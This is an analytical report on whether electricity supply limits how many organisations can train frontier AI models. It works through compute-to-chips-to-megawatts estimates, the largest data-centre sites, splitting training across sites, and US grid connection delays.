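# How electricity limits the number of organisations that can train frontier AI models, and how concentration among them can be tracked

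## What a frontier training run needs in computation, chips and electricity

A large AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its developer sets these numbers by training the model on an enormous body of text. Specialised chips compute the model's prediction of each next piece of text, compare it with the actual one, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This process, called a training run, takes weeks or months. The chips sit in data centres, which are buildings full of servers that need a steady supply of electricity and cooling equipment.

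A frontier training run is one whose computation is close to that of the largest run so far. There is no fixed threshold for "close", so anyone who counts such runs has to state the one they use. A frontier developer is an organisation that carries out frontier training runs, on its own or on rented hardware. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks the inputs to AI, covers five as the largest: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). One possible reason there are so few frontier developers is that hardly any organisations can get enough electricity. Testing this starts with estimating how many chips a run needs for its computation and how many megawatts those chips draw. The assumptions behind these estimates can change the result severalfold.

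### Counting the computation

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Chip makers usually quote a chip's speed in teraFLOPS, or trillions of FLOP per second.

The total for a language model is easy to approximate. The model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and training takes about six FLOP per token for each active parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the US developer Reflection, uses this rule. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active on any one token, and Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. Six times 23.4 billion times 23.8 trillion is about 3.3e24 FLOP, or 33 followed by 23 zeros.

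Beam's main training stage was small by frontier standards. The largest known run, which trained xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 5e26 FLOP, or 150 times as much, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Most of these totals are outside estimates, and some are imprecise. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI relied on little more than Anthropic's remark that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", so its estimate ranges from 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP. The largest known run may also not be the largest, since developers do not disclose every total. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman described GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI work), but he gave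 no FLOP total.

A FLOP total for pretraining, the main stage, also leaves out some of the work that draws power. After pretraining Beam, Reflection trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed. Pretraining used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, while reinforcement learning used about 10,500 for about four weeks, which is more than twice the GPU time. During reinforcement learning, four or five GPUs generated attempts for every one that updated the model.

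### From FLOP to chips

The usual yardstick is NVIDIA's H100, a chip from the previous generation. It runs at about 989 teraFLOPS with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to compute with. NVIDIA's datasheet lists twice these speeds (1,979 and 3,958 teraFLOPS), but according to a footnote, those figures assume "sparsity", a shortcut for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero.

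No run reaches a chip's peak speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Utilisation is the speed a run achieves divided by that peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) calculates a utilisation of 56% for a small run on 128 H100s, based on an observed 558 teraFLOPS and a peak of 989. It also quotes an estimate that even matrix multiplication alone, the operation these chips are built for, reaches at most around 794 teraFLOPS on an H100.

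Large runs use a smaller share of their chips' peak speed. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 430 teraFLOPS per chip (43% of peak) for a stage on 8,192 H100s and 380 (38%) for one on 16,384. These results give a working figure of 40%, but they are two years old and the figure may be too high for other developers. Reflection reached only 21% in steady running on newer chips, and averaged 18% including the slow warm-up after each restart.

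With those inputs, take a run of Grok 4's size, 5e26 FLOP, and give it 100 days.

- 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run needs about 5.8e19 FLOP per second.
- An H100 at 40% of its 16-bit peak delivers about 4.0e14 FLOP per second.
- Dividing one by the other gives about 146,000 H100s.

The 100 days here are days of uninterrupted work, but real runs lose some time. Beam's pretraining recovered from failures 103 times, and only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that Reflection kept. The rest went on restarts, repeated work and 1.7 days when the cluster was used for other purposes.

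### From chips to megawatts

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Its server also needs power for ordinary processors, memory and fans, and network switches between the servers need power too. IT power is the electric power that all of this equipment, including the chips, can draw. Epoch AI calculates it by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to account for the equipment outside the servers. Server power is 1,275 watts per H100, so each chip accounts for 1,453 watts of IT power. In a separate estimate for Grok 4, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's 700 watts by 2.03 to get 1,421 watts. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, 146,000 H100s need a little over 200 megawatts (MW).

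The grid or an on-site power plant has to supply the facility power, which is IT power plus cooling and electrical losses. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud and internet companies and by 1.4 for other operators, which turns the 200-odd MW into about 250 or 300 MW. Companies that announce "gigawatts" often do not make clear whether they mean IT power or facility power. When OpenAI's disclosures pointed to 1.9 gigawatts (GW) for the end of 2025, Epoch AI gave a 90% probability that the figure meant IT power and 10% that it meant facility power.

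Power, measured in megawatts, is the rate at which a site draws electricity, while energy, measured in megawatt-hours, is the amount it uses over time. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours (310,000 megawatt-hours), assuming that average draw was about three quarters of the peak. That is as much electricity as 31 average wind turbines generate in a year. Spread over a full year, it would require a constant 35 MW; over 100 days, it would require nearly 130 MW. A developer that wants to finish sooner therefore needs a bigger connection for the same energy. At the 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumes, the electricity costs $25–62 million, compared with $490 million for the whole run. If electricity keeps developers out, the reason is more likely to be difficulty getting enough power than the price of the energy.

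The conversion fits Grok 4 only fairly well. The worked example gives about 350 million H100-hours for the same 5e26 FLOP, over 40% more than Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's estimates of FLOP and H100-hours can both be right only if the H100s averaged 57% of their 16-bit peak. xAI may have done much of the work in 8-bit numbers, or one of Epoch AI's estimates may be wrong, since both rest largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI itself calls vague.

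The choice of chip matters as much. Epoch AI puts the GB200, from NVIDIA's later Blackwell generation, at 2,090 watts of IT power and 2.53 times the speed of an H100. The table shows the number of chips and megawatts needed for the same 5e26 FLOP under different assumptions, calculated from the inputs above.

| Assumptions for a run of 5e26 FLOP | Chips | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 40% utilisation, 100 days | 146,000 | 212 MW |
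| The same over 270 days | 54,000 | 79 MW |
| H100, 8-bit, 40%, 100 days | 73,000 | 106 MW |
| GB200, 16-bit, 40%, 100 days | 58,000 | 121 MW |
| GB200, 8-bit, 40%, 100 days | 29,000 | 60 MW |
| GB300, 16-bit, with Beam's utilisation and lost time, 100 days | 186,000 | 411 MW |

The GB300 row has the newest chip in the table but needs the most power, because 18% utilisation and 77% productive time leave under 14% of the chip's peak performance. Reflection had partly fixed this by the end of the run, with 92% productive time over the last fifth of the steps. A more experienced developer would presumably do better from the start, but the leading developers do not publish this figure.

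The cheapest way to reduce the power a training run needs is to make the run longer, but Epoch AI judges that runs of more than about nine months are not worth it for economic reasons. Its analysis of run lengths expected frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. Epoch AI also believes that most frontier runs already use 8-bit training, though Beam, one of the few recent runs with published details, mainly used 16-bit training.

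The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of Astra's training run. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) reports the NVIDIA chief executive's statement that the model trained on about 100,000 or more Grace Blackwell chips. The article takes the number to mean server racks, but Brockman spoke of GPUs, and a rack holds 72 of them. If these were GB200s, 100,000 of them would need about 209 MW of IT power. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, they would perform about 8.6e26 FLOP in 100 days, well above Grok 4's total. Neither the utilisation nor the length of the run is public, so this shows only that a larger run than Grok 4's is plausible.

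### One unit for different chips

Developers use many kinds of chip: several generations from NVIDIA, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium. To add them up, Epoch AI converts each into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak 8-bit speed. The formula in Epoch AI's methodology is

H100e = (number of chips × peak 8-bit FLOP per second of each chip) / 1.979e15

where the divisor is the H100's own 8-bit speed without sparsity. One of Google's TPUv7 chips is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

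H100-equivalents (H100e) measure a chip's theoretical speed and leave out much else, including its memory and its links to other chips. NVIDIA's H100 NVL has more memory than the standard H100 (94 gigabytes rather than 80) but slower links to neighbouring chips (600 gigabytes per second rather than 900). It counts as 0.84 H100e for every job, although one job may be limited by memory and another by the links.

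A count in H100e also leaves out networking, which is a larger omission for training because thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step. Each chip in Reflection's 72-GPU racks had 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth to the others in its rack, but only 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second between racks. Reflection arranged the model so that the heaviest traffic stayed inside a rack, and it gained 10% in speed by replacing software that had been slowing communication. It used only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for the main job and kept the others as spares. A count in H100e includes all 72, and it is the same whether the chips are in one tightly linked cluster or scattered over a continent.

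Number formats also distort the count. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead. Such a chip would count as half an H100e even if it matched the H100 in 16-bit work, which made up most of Beam's training. H100e is good enough for comparing fleets that differ by a factor of two or more, but it isn't precise enough to show which of two similar fleets could finish a given run first.

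### Who is who at a training site

The power at a frontier training site is rarely under one organisation's control. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a well-documented example. Baxtel's data-centre directory entry, *OpenAI*, names AEP Texas as the utility and Lancium as the landlord. According to Robb (2025), in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, Lancium's role is only to find the land and provide the power infrastructure. Crusoe built the eight data-centre buildings and leases them to Oracle. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. According to Cleanview, an energy-data company, the electricity comes from the Texas grid and from large gas-fired generation on the site.

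By July 2026 Epoch AI put the Abilene campus at 824 MW of IT power and about 1.02 million H100e, enough for seven runs like the H100 example at once. Cleanview's figure of about 1.2 GW for the campus matches Epoch AI's estimate of facility power, which is 147 MW for each of eight buildings, or 1,176 MW in total. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 3.6 million H100e on 1,400 MW for another Stargate site under construction twenty kilometres away. That is about twice as much computing per megawatt as at Abilene, so a forecast of who can train frontier models that counts only megawatts will be wrong within a few years.

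The division of roles affects whether electricity limits the number of frontier developers. OpenAI uses Abilene without owning the land, the buildings or the chips. If the grid connection had been late, Lancium, Crusoe and Oracle would have been affected first, and OpenAI would have lost training capacity only if it could not rent the equivalent elsewhere. The number of frontier developers can therefore stay the same when power is scarce at every site, and it can fall when power is plentiful because a developer lacks money or chips. Comparing the number of developers with the megawatts available is not enough to show whether electricity is the limit.

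## How much power one frontier developer needs, and whether it must be in one place

The argument that electricity caps the number of frontier developers has four premises:

1. Frontier training runs need more and more power.
2. The power for a run has to be at one site.
3. Few organisations can obtain that much power at one site.
4. An organisation that cannot obtain it is shut out of frontier training.

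The argument depends on all four. For instance, if a developer can spread a training run over several smaller sites, it matters much less that few organisations can get a gigawatt in one place. Whether power needs will keep growing and whether the power must be in one place are mostly engineering questions, and there is now a fair amount of data on both.

### How fast the power for one run is growing

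*Scaling Intelligence*, a 2025 white paper by Epoch AI and the electricity industry research institute EPRI, projected that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The largest runs at the time drew somewhat more than 100 MW.

The white paper's projection starts with training computation growing four- to fivefold a year. Power grows more slowly for two reasons. Leading AI chips do about 40% more computation per unit of energy each year. Training runs have also been getting longer, by 26–50% a year, and a longer run needs less power for the same computation. Many runs already last over 100 days, so Epoch AI and EPRI expected run length to grow by only 10–20% a year up to 2030. With the 40% efficiency gain, the midpoints of the ranges for computation and future run length give 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8 times as much power each year. Epoch AI and EPRI's own range for annual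 power growth is 2.2 to 2.9 times, and the historical rate is 2.2 times.

The power a developer needs depends heavily on how long its training runs last. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs, and expects that contribution to end around 2027. If developers then use more chips to keep computation growing at the same rate, power has to grow 3.2-fold a year (4.5 / 1.4). If they instead accept slower growth in computation, power need not grow any faster than before.

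More recent figures support both higher and lower estimates of growth. Epoch AI now estimates that training computation grows fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. By the same calculation, that would raise power about 3.1-fold a year, slightly above the white paper's range. However, the largest known run has not kept up with this trend. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* named Grok 4's run as the largest to date in October 2025, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known in July 2026. Nine months of fivefold annual growth should have produced a run more than three times as large. GPT-6 Astra's run may well have been larger than Grok 4's, but its estimated 209 MW is only about double the 100 MW that the largest runs had passed by 2025, which fits the low end of the projection. The trend itself is also less certain than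 it looks, because there is little data on closed frontier models after early 2025, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes.

Growth may have slowed because developers have been spending their computation on experiments. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model to date, yet it did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said that a company wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits to a large run. If so, the slowdown may be temporary, since the experiments are partly preparation for larger runs.

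Public debate often concerns the total power demand of AI data centres. In *AI is going to run out of power*, Horton (2026) writes that US AI data centres will grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW by 2030, and that another five years at that pace would take them to 500 GW. The 50 GW figure comes from the same work by Epoch AI and EPRI, who called it "plausible" but added that the power supply might not grow fast enough. It covers all companies and all uses of AI, so it is a poor guide to what any one developer needs.

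### The record for the largest site

The growth of the largest sites is easier to observe than the growth of training runs, because satellites can photograph buildings and cooling equipment. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling about every seven months. The table shows the successive records in Epoch AI's mid-2026 data, the last two of which were still projections at publication.

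| Date | Site | Owner | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 |
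| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 820,000 (projected) |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,100,000 (projected) |

The growth rate is uncertain because there are so few data points. When Epoch AI randomly varied the dates and capacities within their likely errors, 90% of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3x and 5.1x per year.

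The order of the record holders is less certain still. By November 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first with 1.112 million H100e, followed by Abilene, New Carlisle and Fairwater Atlanta. A Google site in Pryor, Oklahoma, was fifth with 637,000. Meta's Prometheus had dropped out of the top five, although Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 760,000 H100e would have put it ahead of Pryor. Epoch AI must have lowered that estimate, so Meta may never have held the record. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated the same month, puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100e, about a third more than the ranking does.

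Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt. Colossus 1 opened with 100,000 H100e, which need about 145 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first in November 2026, at 1,037 MW. That is a sevenfold increase in a little over two years, or about 2.5-fold a year, within the range Epoch AI and EPRI projected for training runs. Colossus 2 has more computing capacity than New Carlisle but needs only 946 MW.

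Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. After that, it projects 3.5 million H100e at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion by January 2028. The largest planned site by power is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW in 2028. According to *SpaceXAI已建成“全球最强AI训练集群”，马斯克称明年规模再扩大约10倍* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Elon Musk told SpaceX staff that SpaceXAI's data centres would grow from 1.4 GW to 10 GW by the end of 2027. Musk's figure is best read as an ambition, because Epoch AI projects 1,531 MW for Colossus 2 in 2027 and, after reviewing all the known candidates, judged that the record for the largest site would probably not outpace its trend through 2028.

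A record-sized site doesn't necessarily mean a record-sized training run, because owners can divide a site between users. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 as serving SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. But if computation per run grows fivefold a year while the largest site grows 3.3-fold, runs have to get longer, use their chips better or take up more of the site each year. Epoch AI earlier projected that the largest run would use about 2.5 million H100e within two years, more than any site has today. If that trend resumes, developers will have a reason to combine sites.

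### One run and the whole fleet

A developer needs far more power than its largest training run does. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of a developer's research computing spending goes into the final training runs for its released models. They used the research computing spending that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they went public in January 2026. For each released model, they divided the training FLOP by the speed at which the chips probably ran to get GPU-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50–3.00 per GPU-hour. They compared the totals with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

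| Developer | Research spending on computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (H2 2024 to H1 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. The figures are also shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation, because chips usually sit idle more during experiments than during a final run. Even so, the share for final runs still appears to be well under half at all three companies.

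Power figures for OpenAI show a similar pattern. A 209 MW run would have used 11% of the 1.9 GW that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026, and the same run would use about 4% of either company's capacity. The white paper with EPRI estimated that training, experiments and serving customers each take about a third of AI's power. That is hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's results unless "training" includes a lot besides final runs. Denain and Wu's figures deserve more weight because they are based partly on company accounts.

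Power needs are growing, but most of the gigawatts that developers contract for are not for a single training run. Most experiments are much smaller than the final run, and copies of a finished model can serve customers from any number of sites. Anthropic uses six sites with three different owners, according to Epoch AI's mid-2026 data. A developer that can get 200 MW at one site and the rest of its power elsewhere could carry out a run of Astra's apparent size.

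A developer that follows the leaders might manage without most of the computing used outside final training runs. If most research computing goes into finding out what works, a follower can skip some of that work by reading the leaders' papers, studying their models or training on their models' output. Denain and Wu checked whether followers use a larger share of their research computing for final runs, as this would predict. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. They considered the evidence inconclusive because it covered only three companies and had wide error margins.

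### Why the chips sit close together

If power needs keep growing at the projected rate, a single site will eventually be hard to supply. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports on an April 2025 Epoch AI paper, which extrapolated that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power. Epoch AI thought the industry could probably find the chips and the money, but was less sure about the power, because no industrial facility uses that much. It suggested dividing the training among several sites instead.

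The simplest way to divide training across sites is data parallelism. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the text. In each step, every site calculates a gradient, a list with one correction for each parameter. The sites exchange their gradients, average them and apply the result before starting the next step, so all copies stay identical.

The size of the gradient makes it hard to split training between sites. A model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits (two bytes) each, has a gradient of 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. A link that carries 10 terabits per second takes 1.6 seconds to send it one way, and a site that waits for the averaged gradient before continuing needs another 1.6 seconds. Distance adds little to this, because a signal in optical fibre takes 5 microseconds per kilometre, or 5 milliseconds over 1,000 km.

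How much a 1.6-second transfer slows training depends on the number of steps. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, was trained in about 235,000 steps. A 100-day run with that many steps has 37 seconds for each, and if the chips sit idle during each one-way transfer, the transfers waste 4.4 days in total. An ordinary business connection of 10 gigabits per second is a thousand times slower, so the transfers would take 27 minutes per step and about 12 years over the whole run.

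Other ways of splitting the work are harder to use across distant sites. Tensor parallelism divides individual multiplications between chips, which then have to exchange results many times within each training step. Developers can therefore put whole copies of the model at different sites, but the chips that run each copy generally have to be close together.

Companies have already split training between copies of a model in separate buildings or data centres, though on a modest scale. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and in May 2025 NVIDIA tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

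### A 10 GW run on 23 sites

In its October 2025 study, Epoch AI considered a much larger case, with hypothetical data centres next to 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. Each plant has 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. Together the sites would have 10 GW of power and about 3.7 million GB200s. At 30% utilisation, they could perform 5e28 FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times Grok 4's training compute.

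The study uses pretraining as the worst case, since it needs the most communication. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. The calculation then goes as follows:

- Each step can process about 1.1 billion tokens before larger steps stop being worthwhile, so the run takes 1.8 million steps.
- In 100 days, that leaves 4.8 seconds per step.
- To lose no more than 5% of the time, the sites have to exchange gradients in about 0.25 seconds.
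- A gradient of 72 trillion 16-bit numbers is 1,152 terabits. Over links of 6,000 terabits per second it takes 0.19 seconds, and the signal needs another 0.024 seconds to travel the length of the network.

Such links would carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI found them surprisingly cheap. The fibre would cost about $290 million to lay, and the switches would cost $120 million. The data centres would cost around $90 billion to build and the racks of chips another $150 billion, so the network would add less than 1% to the total cost.

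The result depends on each step using 1.1 billion tokens, a figure Epoch AI extrapolated from published research on much smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million. With steps of that size, the same run would have only 0.27 seconds for each step, and exchanging gradients would nearly double the run's length unless the chips could keep computing during the exchange. More fibre would help, and a developer could afford several times as much. Epoch AI also acknowledges that these plants would probably not provide so much of their capacity, and uses them to represent the power that might be available nearby.

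Companies may not want to split training across sites even if it is technically feasible. More links mean more failures, and each site needs its own permits and workers. A future training method might also need more communication than the fibre between sites can carry. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to build single campuses as large as they can and to spread runs out only when they must, most likely at scales above 10 GW. Even then, it expects each site to be between hundreds of megawatts and a few gigawatts.

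Microsoft has gone furthest in public towards a network of this kind, describing a plan to link large data centres in different regions, including its Fairwater sites, so that they can train models together. By Epoch AI's estimates, Fairwater Atlanta had 769,000 H100e in November 2026 and Fairwater Wisconsin had 450,000 in May. Their total of about 1.2 million is slightly more than that of Colossus 2, the largest single site, so Microsoft could match that site's capacity by linking two smaller ones. But a plan is weaker evidence than a finished training run, and in mid-2026 Epoch AI still described clusters that span several campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only below frontier scale.

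### Synchronising less often

Developers without their own fibre can instead have their sites communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then exchange and average the total changes to their copies, update the shared model and start again. Douillard and colleagues found only a small loss of quality with up to 500 steps between exchanges. In the trillion-parameter example, the 27-minute transfer over a business connection would then happen once every 500 steps, which averages about 3 seconds per step.

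Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes several refinements. Sites can send each correction using fewer bits, down to four, or send only the largest corrections and save the rest for later. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges different parts of the model in turn while training continues. With 4-bit corrections, this reduces the required bandwidth about a hundredfold compared with exchanging everything at every step. Pluralis Research, a start-up, divides the model itself between participants, so no single computer has to hold all of it.

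The loss of quality grows with the number of participants, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Going from one participant to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computation, so a developer needs 1.5 times as much to reach the same result. Epoch AI calculates that 10,000 participants would need six times the computation if every further eightfold increase multiplies the requirement by another 1.5. On the same assumption, the 23 sites in the 10 GW study would need about 1.8 times as much. A developer that can afford 10 GW of chips would be much better off paying $410 million for the fibre. These methods are mainly useful to organisations that have many small sources of computing power and no way to link them properly.

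Such organisations have trained working models, but small ones. At the end of 2025, the largest pretraining runs over the internet were Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, Nous Research's Consilience and an 8-billion-parameter model from Pluralis. Each used between 6e22 and 6e23 FLOP, at most about a thousandth of Grok 4's total. INTELLECT-1 performed about as well as a conventional model trained with similar computation, which suggests that the loss of quality from training over the internet is tolerable at that size. The largest active network, Covenant AI's Templar, was training a 72-billion-parameter model at 9e17 FLOP per second. A hundred days at that speed would take about 8e24 FLOP, roughly a sixtieth of Grok 4's total.

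The compute used in these runs had been growing about twentyfold a year since 2020. If that continued through 2026, the largest would now use around 1e25 FLOP, about a fortieth of what Grok 4 used. Epoch AI estimated that catching up with frontier training would take another five and a half years even if both kept growing at the same rates, and doubted that volunteers and small companies could gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4e18 FLOP per second, less than three times Templar's speed.

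Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining because the chips that generate attempts at tasks don't exchange gradients. They need a reasonably recent copy of the model, and Epoch AI notes that one two to five updates old is often good enough. Prime Intellect relied on this tolerance for older copies when training INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model for which more than 800 participants generated attempts over the internet. For Beam, Reflection's figures imply that generating attempts took more than half of the combined GPU time for pretraining and reinforcement learning. If frontier developers divide their computation similarly, less than half of it has to be near the chips that update the model.

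### How much of a run still needs one site

One large site, used in full, is enough for a training run as big as the largest known ones. Epoch AI's mid-2026 data includes about twenty sites with the equivalent of at least 146,000 H100 chips, enough for a 100-day run of Grok 4's size. Their owners include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, SpaceXAI and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips.

A training run of several gigawatts does not have to be at one site. Dedicated fibre is cheap compared with the chips, and no known technical obstacle prevents splitting the run across a dozen or more large sites, although nobody has publicly demonstrated this at the frontier. A government could also secure enough power for a single site. Epoch AI calculates that a US national project could bring the planned site at Abilene, Texas, or the one at Homer City, Pennsylvania, up to 7.4 GW by requisitioning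 power from nearby plants. This would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's.

Splitting a run across sites changes where the power has to be, but doesn't reduce the total. Each site in Epoch AI's study still needs at least 300 MW, and one developer has to control or rent all the sites at the same time. Splitting therefore helps companies that already have several large sites much more than it helps a newcomer. A newcomer must be able to obtain a few hundred megawatts at one site today and, if runs grow as projected, several gigawatts over a handful of linked sites by 2030.

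## Who can obtain a gigawatt, how fast and at what cost

The largest training sites now draw roughly a gigawatt. The third premise is that few organisations can obtain that much power in one place, and whether it holds depends on how soon they need it. In some US regions, companies wait as long as seven years to bring data centres and other large sites online, according to *Large Load Reform*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. But SpaceXAI advertises that it built its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. As Horton notes, it has been running dozens of portable gas turbines there, which let a site avoid much of the wait for grid power.

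### What a grid connection involves

A company that wants to build a data centre first needs land near a high-voltage line. Until recently this was fairly easy. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026), an article for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes how Amazon would find a utility with spare capacity on its network, sign up as a large customer and buy power under long-term contracts. Now almost any large new site requires a grid upgrade, so the wait depends heavily on the location. *Transmission Planning with Large Loads* (2026), by ESIG, an association of grid specialists, recommends that planners show companies where they can connect soon and where they would have to wait for major upgrades.

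The company then applies for a connection. The utility or grid operator simulates how the new demand would change power flows across the network and works out which upgrades the site needs. At PJM, the largest US grid operator, these studies seem to take about two years. In November 2026 PJM asked the federal energy regulator, FERC, to approve a 12-month process that "should be twice as fast as the current process", according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. PJM expects to open applications in late November 2027, so the faster studies probably won't produce results before the end of 2028. The proposal responds to orders that FERC sent in June 2026 to six grid operators, which together serve nearly two thirds of US demand.

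The data centre next needs a substation, where transformers reduce the grid's high voltage to a level that the data centre can use. Manufacturers make the largest transformers to order, and Horton writes that deliveries have recently taken five years or more. Manufacturers are wary of expanding too fast because of the last boom. US companies added more than 200 GW of power plants between 2000 and 2005, but demand fell, and by 2005 the transformer maker ABB was closing factories and laying off a tenth of its transformer staff.

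If the existing lines are full, someone also has to build new ones. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report* (2025) counts 888 miles of new line at 345 kilovolts or more in 2024, up from 322 miles in 2023. Before the recent growth in demand, a US Department of Energy study had indicated a need for about 5,000 miles a year.

The company also needs a contract for the electricity itself. Even if it buys from a neighbouring power plant, it may still have to use the grid. Amazon bought a campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but FERC rejected the plant owner's request to send the campus more power directly. Other utilities had argued that this would let Amazon avoid grid fees and leave other customers to cover them. Amazon now pays for delivery over the grid, as other customers do.

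Finally, the site needs permits. Local authorities typically require building, water and air quality permits, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Even a site that runs on grid power normally needs an air permit, because its diesel backup generators pollute the air. Permitting can also stop a project altogether. New York State has placed a moratorium on new data centres, and Texas has frozen new permits.

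These steps can overlap, so the total wait can be shorter than the sum of the individual waits. For example, a company might order transformers before the connection study is finished if it accepts the risk of having nowhere to use them. But the slowest step sets the opening date, and a wait of five to seven years is longer than most AI companies can plan for. Power Magazine says a multiyear timeline can have the same effect as a refusal from the utility.

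### Why the queues exceed what anyone will build

At the end of 2024, large new customers were asking the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, for 63 GW. By June 2026 they were asking for 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record peak demand. About 90% of the 474 GW was for data centres. Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, has a record peak demand of 33.3 GW. Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026) reports that requests to Oncor for data centres total 293 GW.

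Most of these data centres will probably never be built. TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?* reports an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that US data-centre companies have requested 1,066 GW in total, and that utilities will commit to serving about 28% of it. They have firmly committed to about 12% so far. Companies often request power for the same project from several utilities because they don't know which can serve them first. Other requests come from speculators who have no customer, and sometimes no land, and hope to sell a site with a grid connection.

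The number of requests drops when applicants have to put money at risk. Exelon, which owns utilities in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, began requiring customers to sign contracts committing them to provide credit and cover shortfalls in revenue. The data-centre demand it considered highly probable then fell from 18 GW at the end of 2025 to about 11 GW in the second quarter of 2026. Texas is trying to separate serious projects from speculative ones before it studies them. Oncor submitted 45 GW for this process, and ERCOT conditionally accepted 24 GW as "base load", of which 10 GW was already connected. The classifications must still pass an audit in December.

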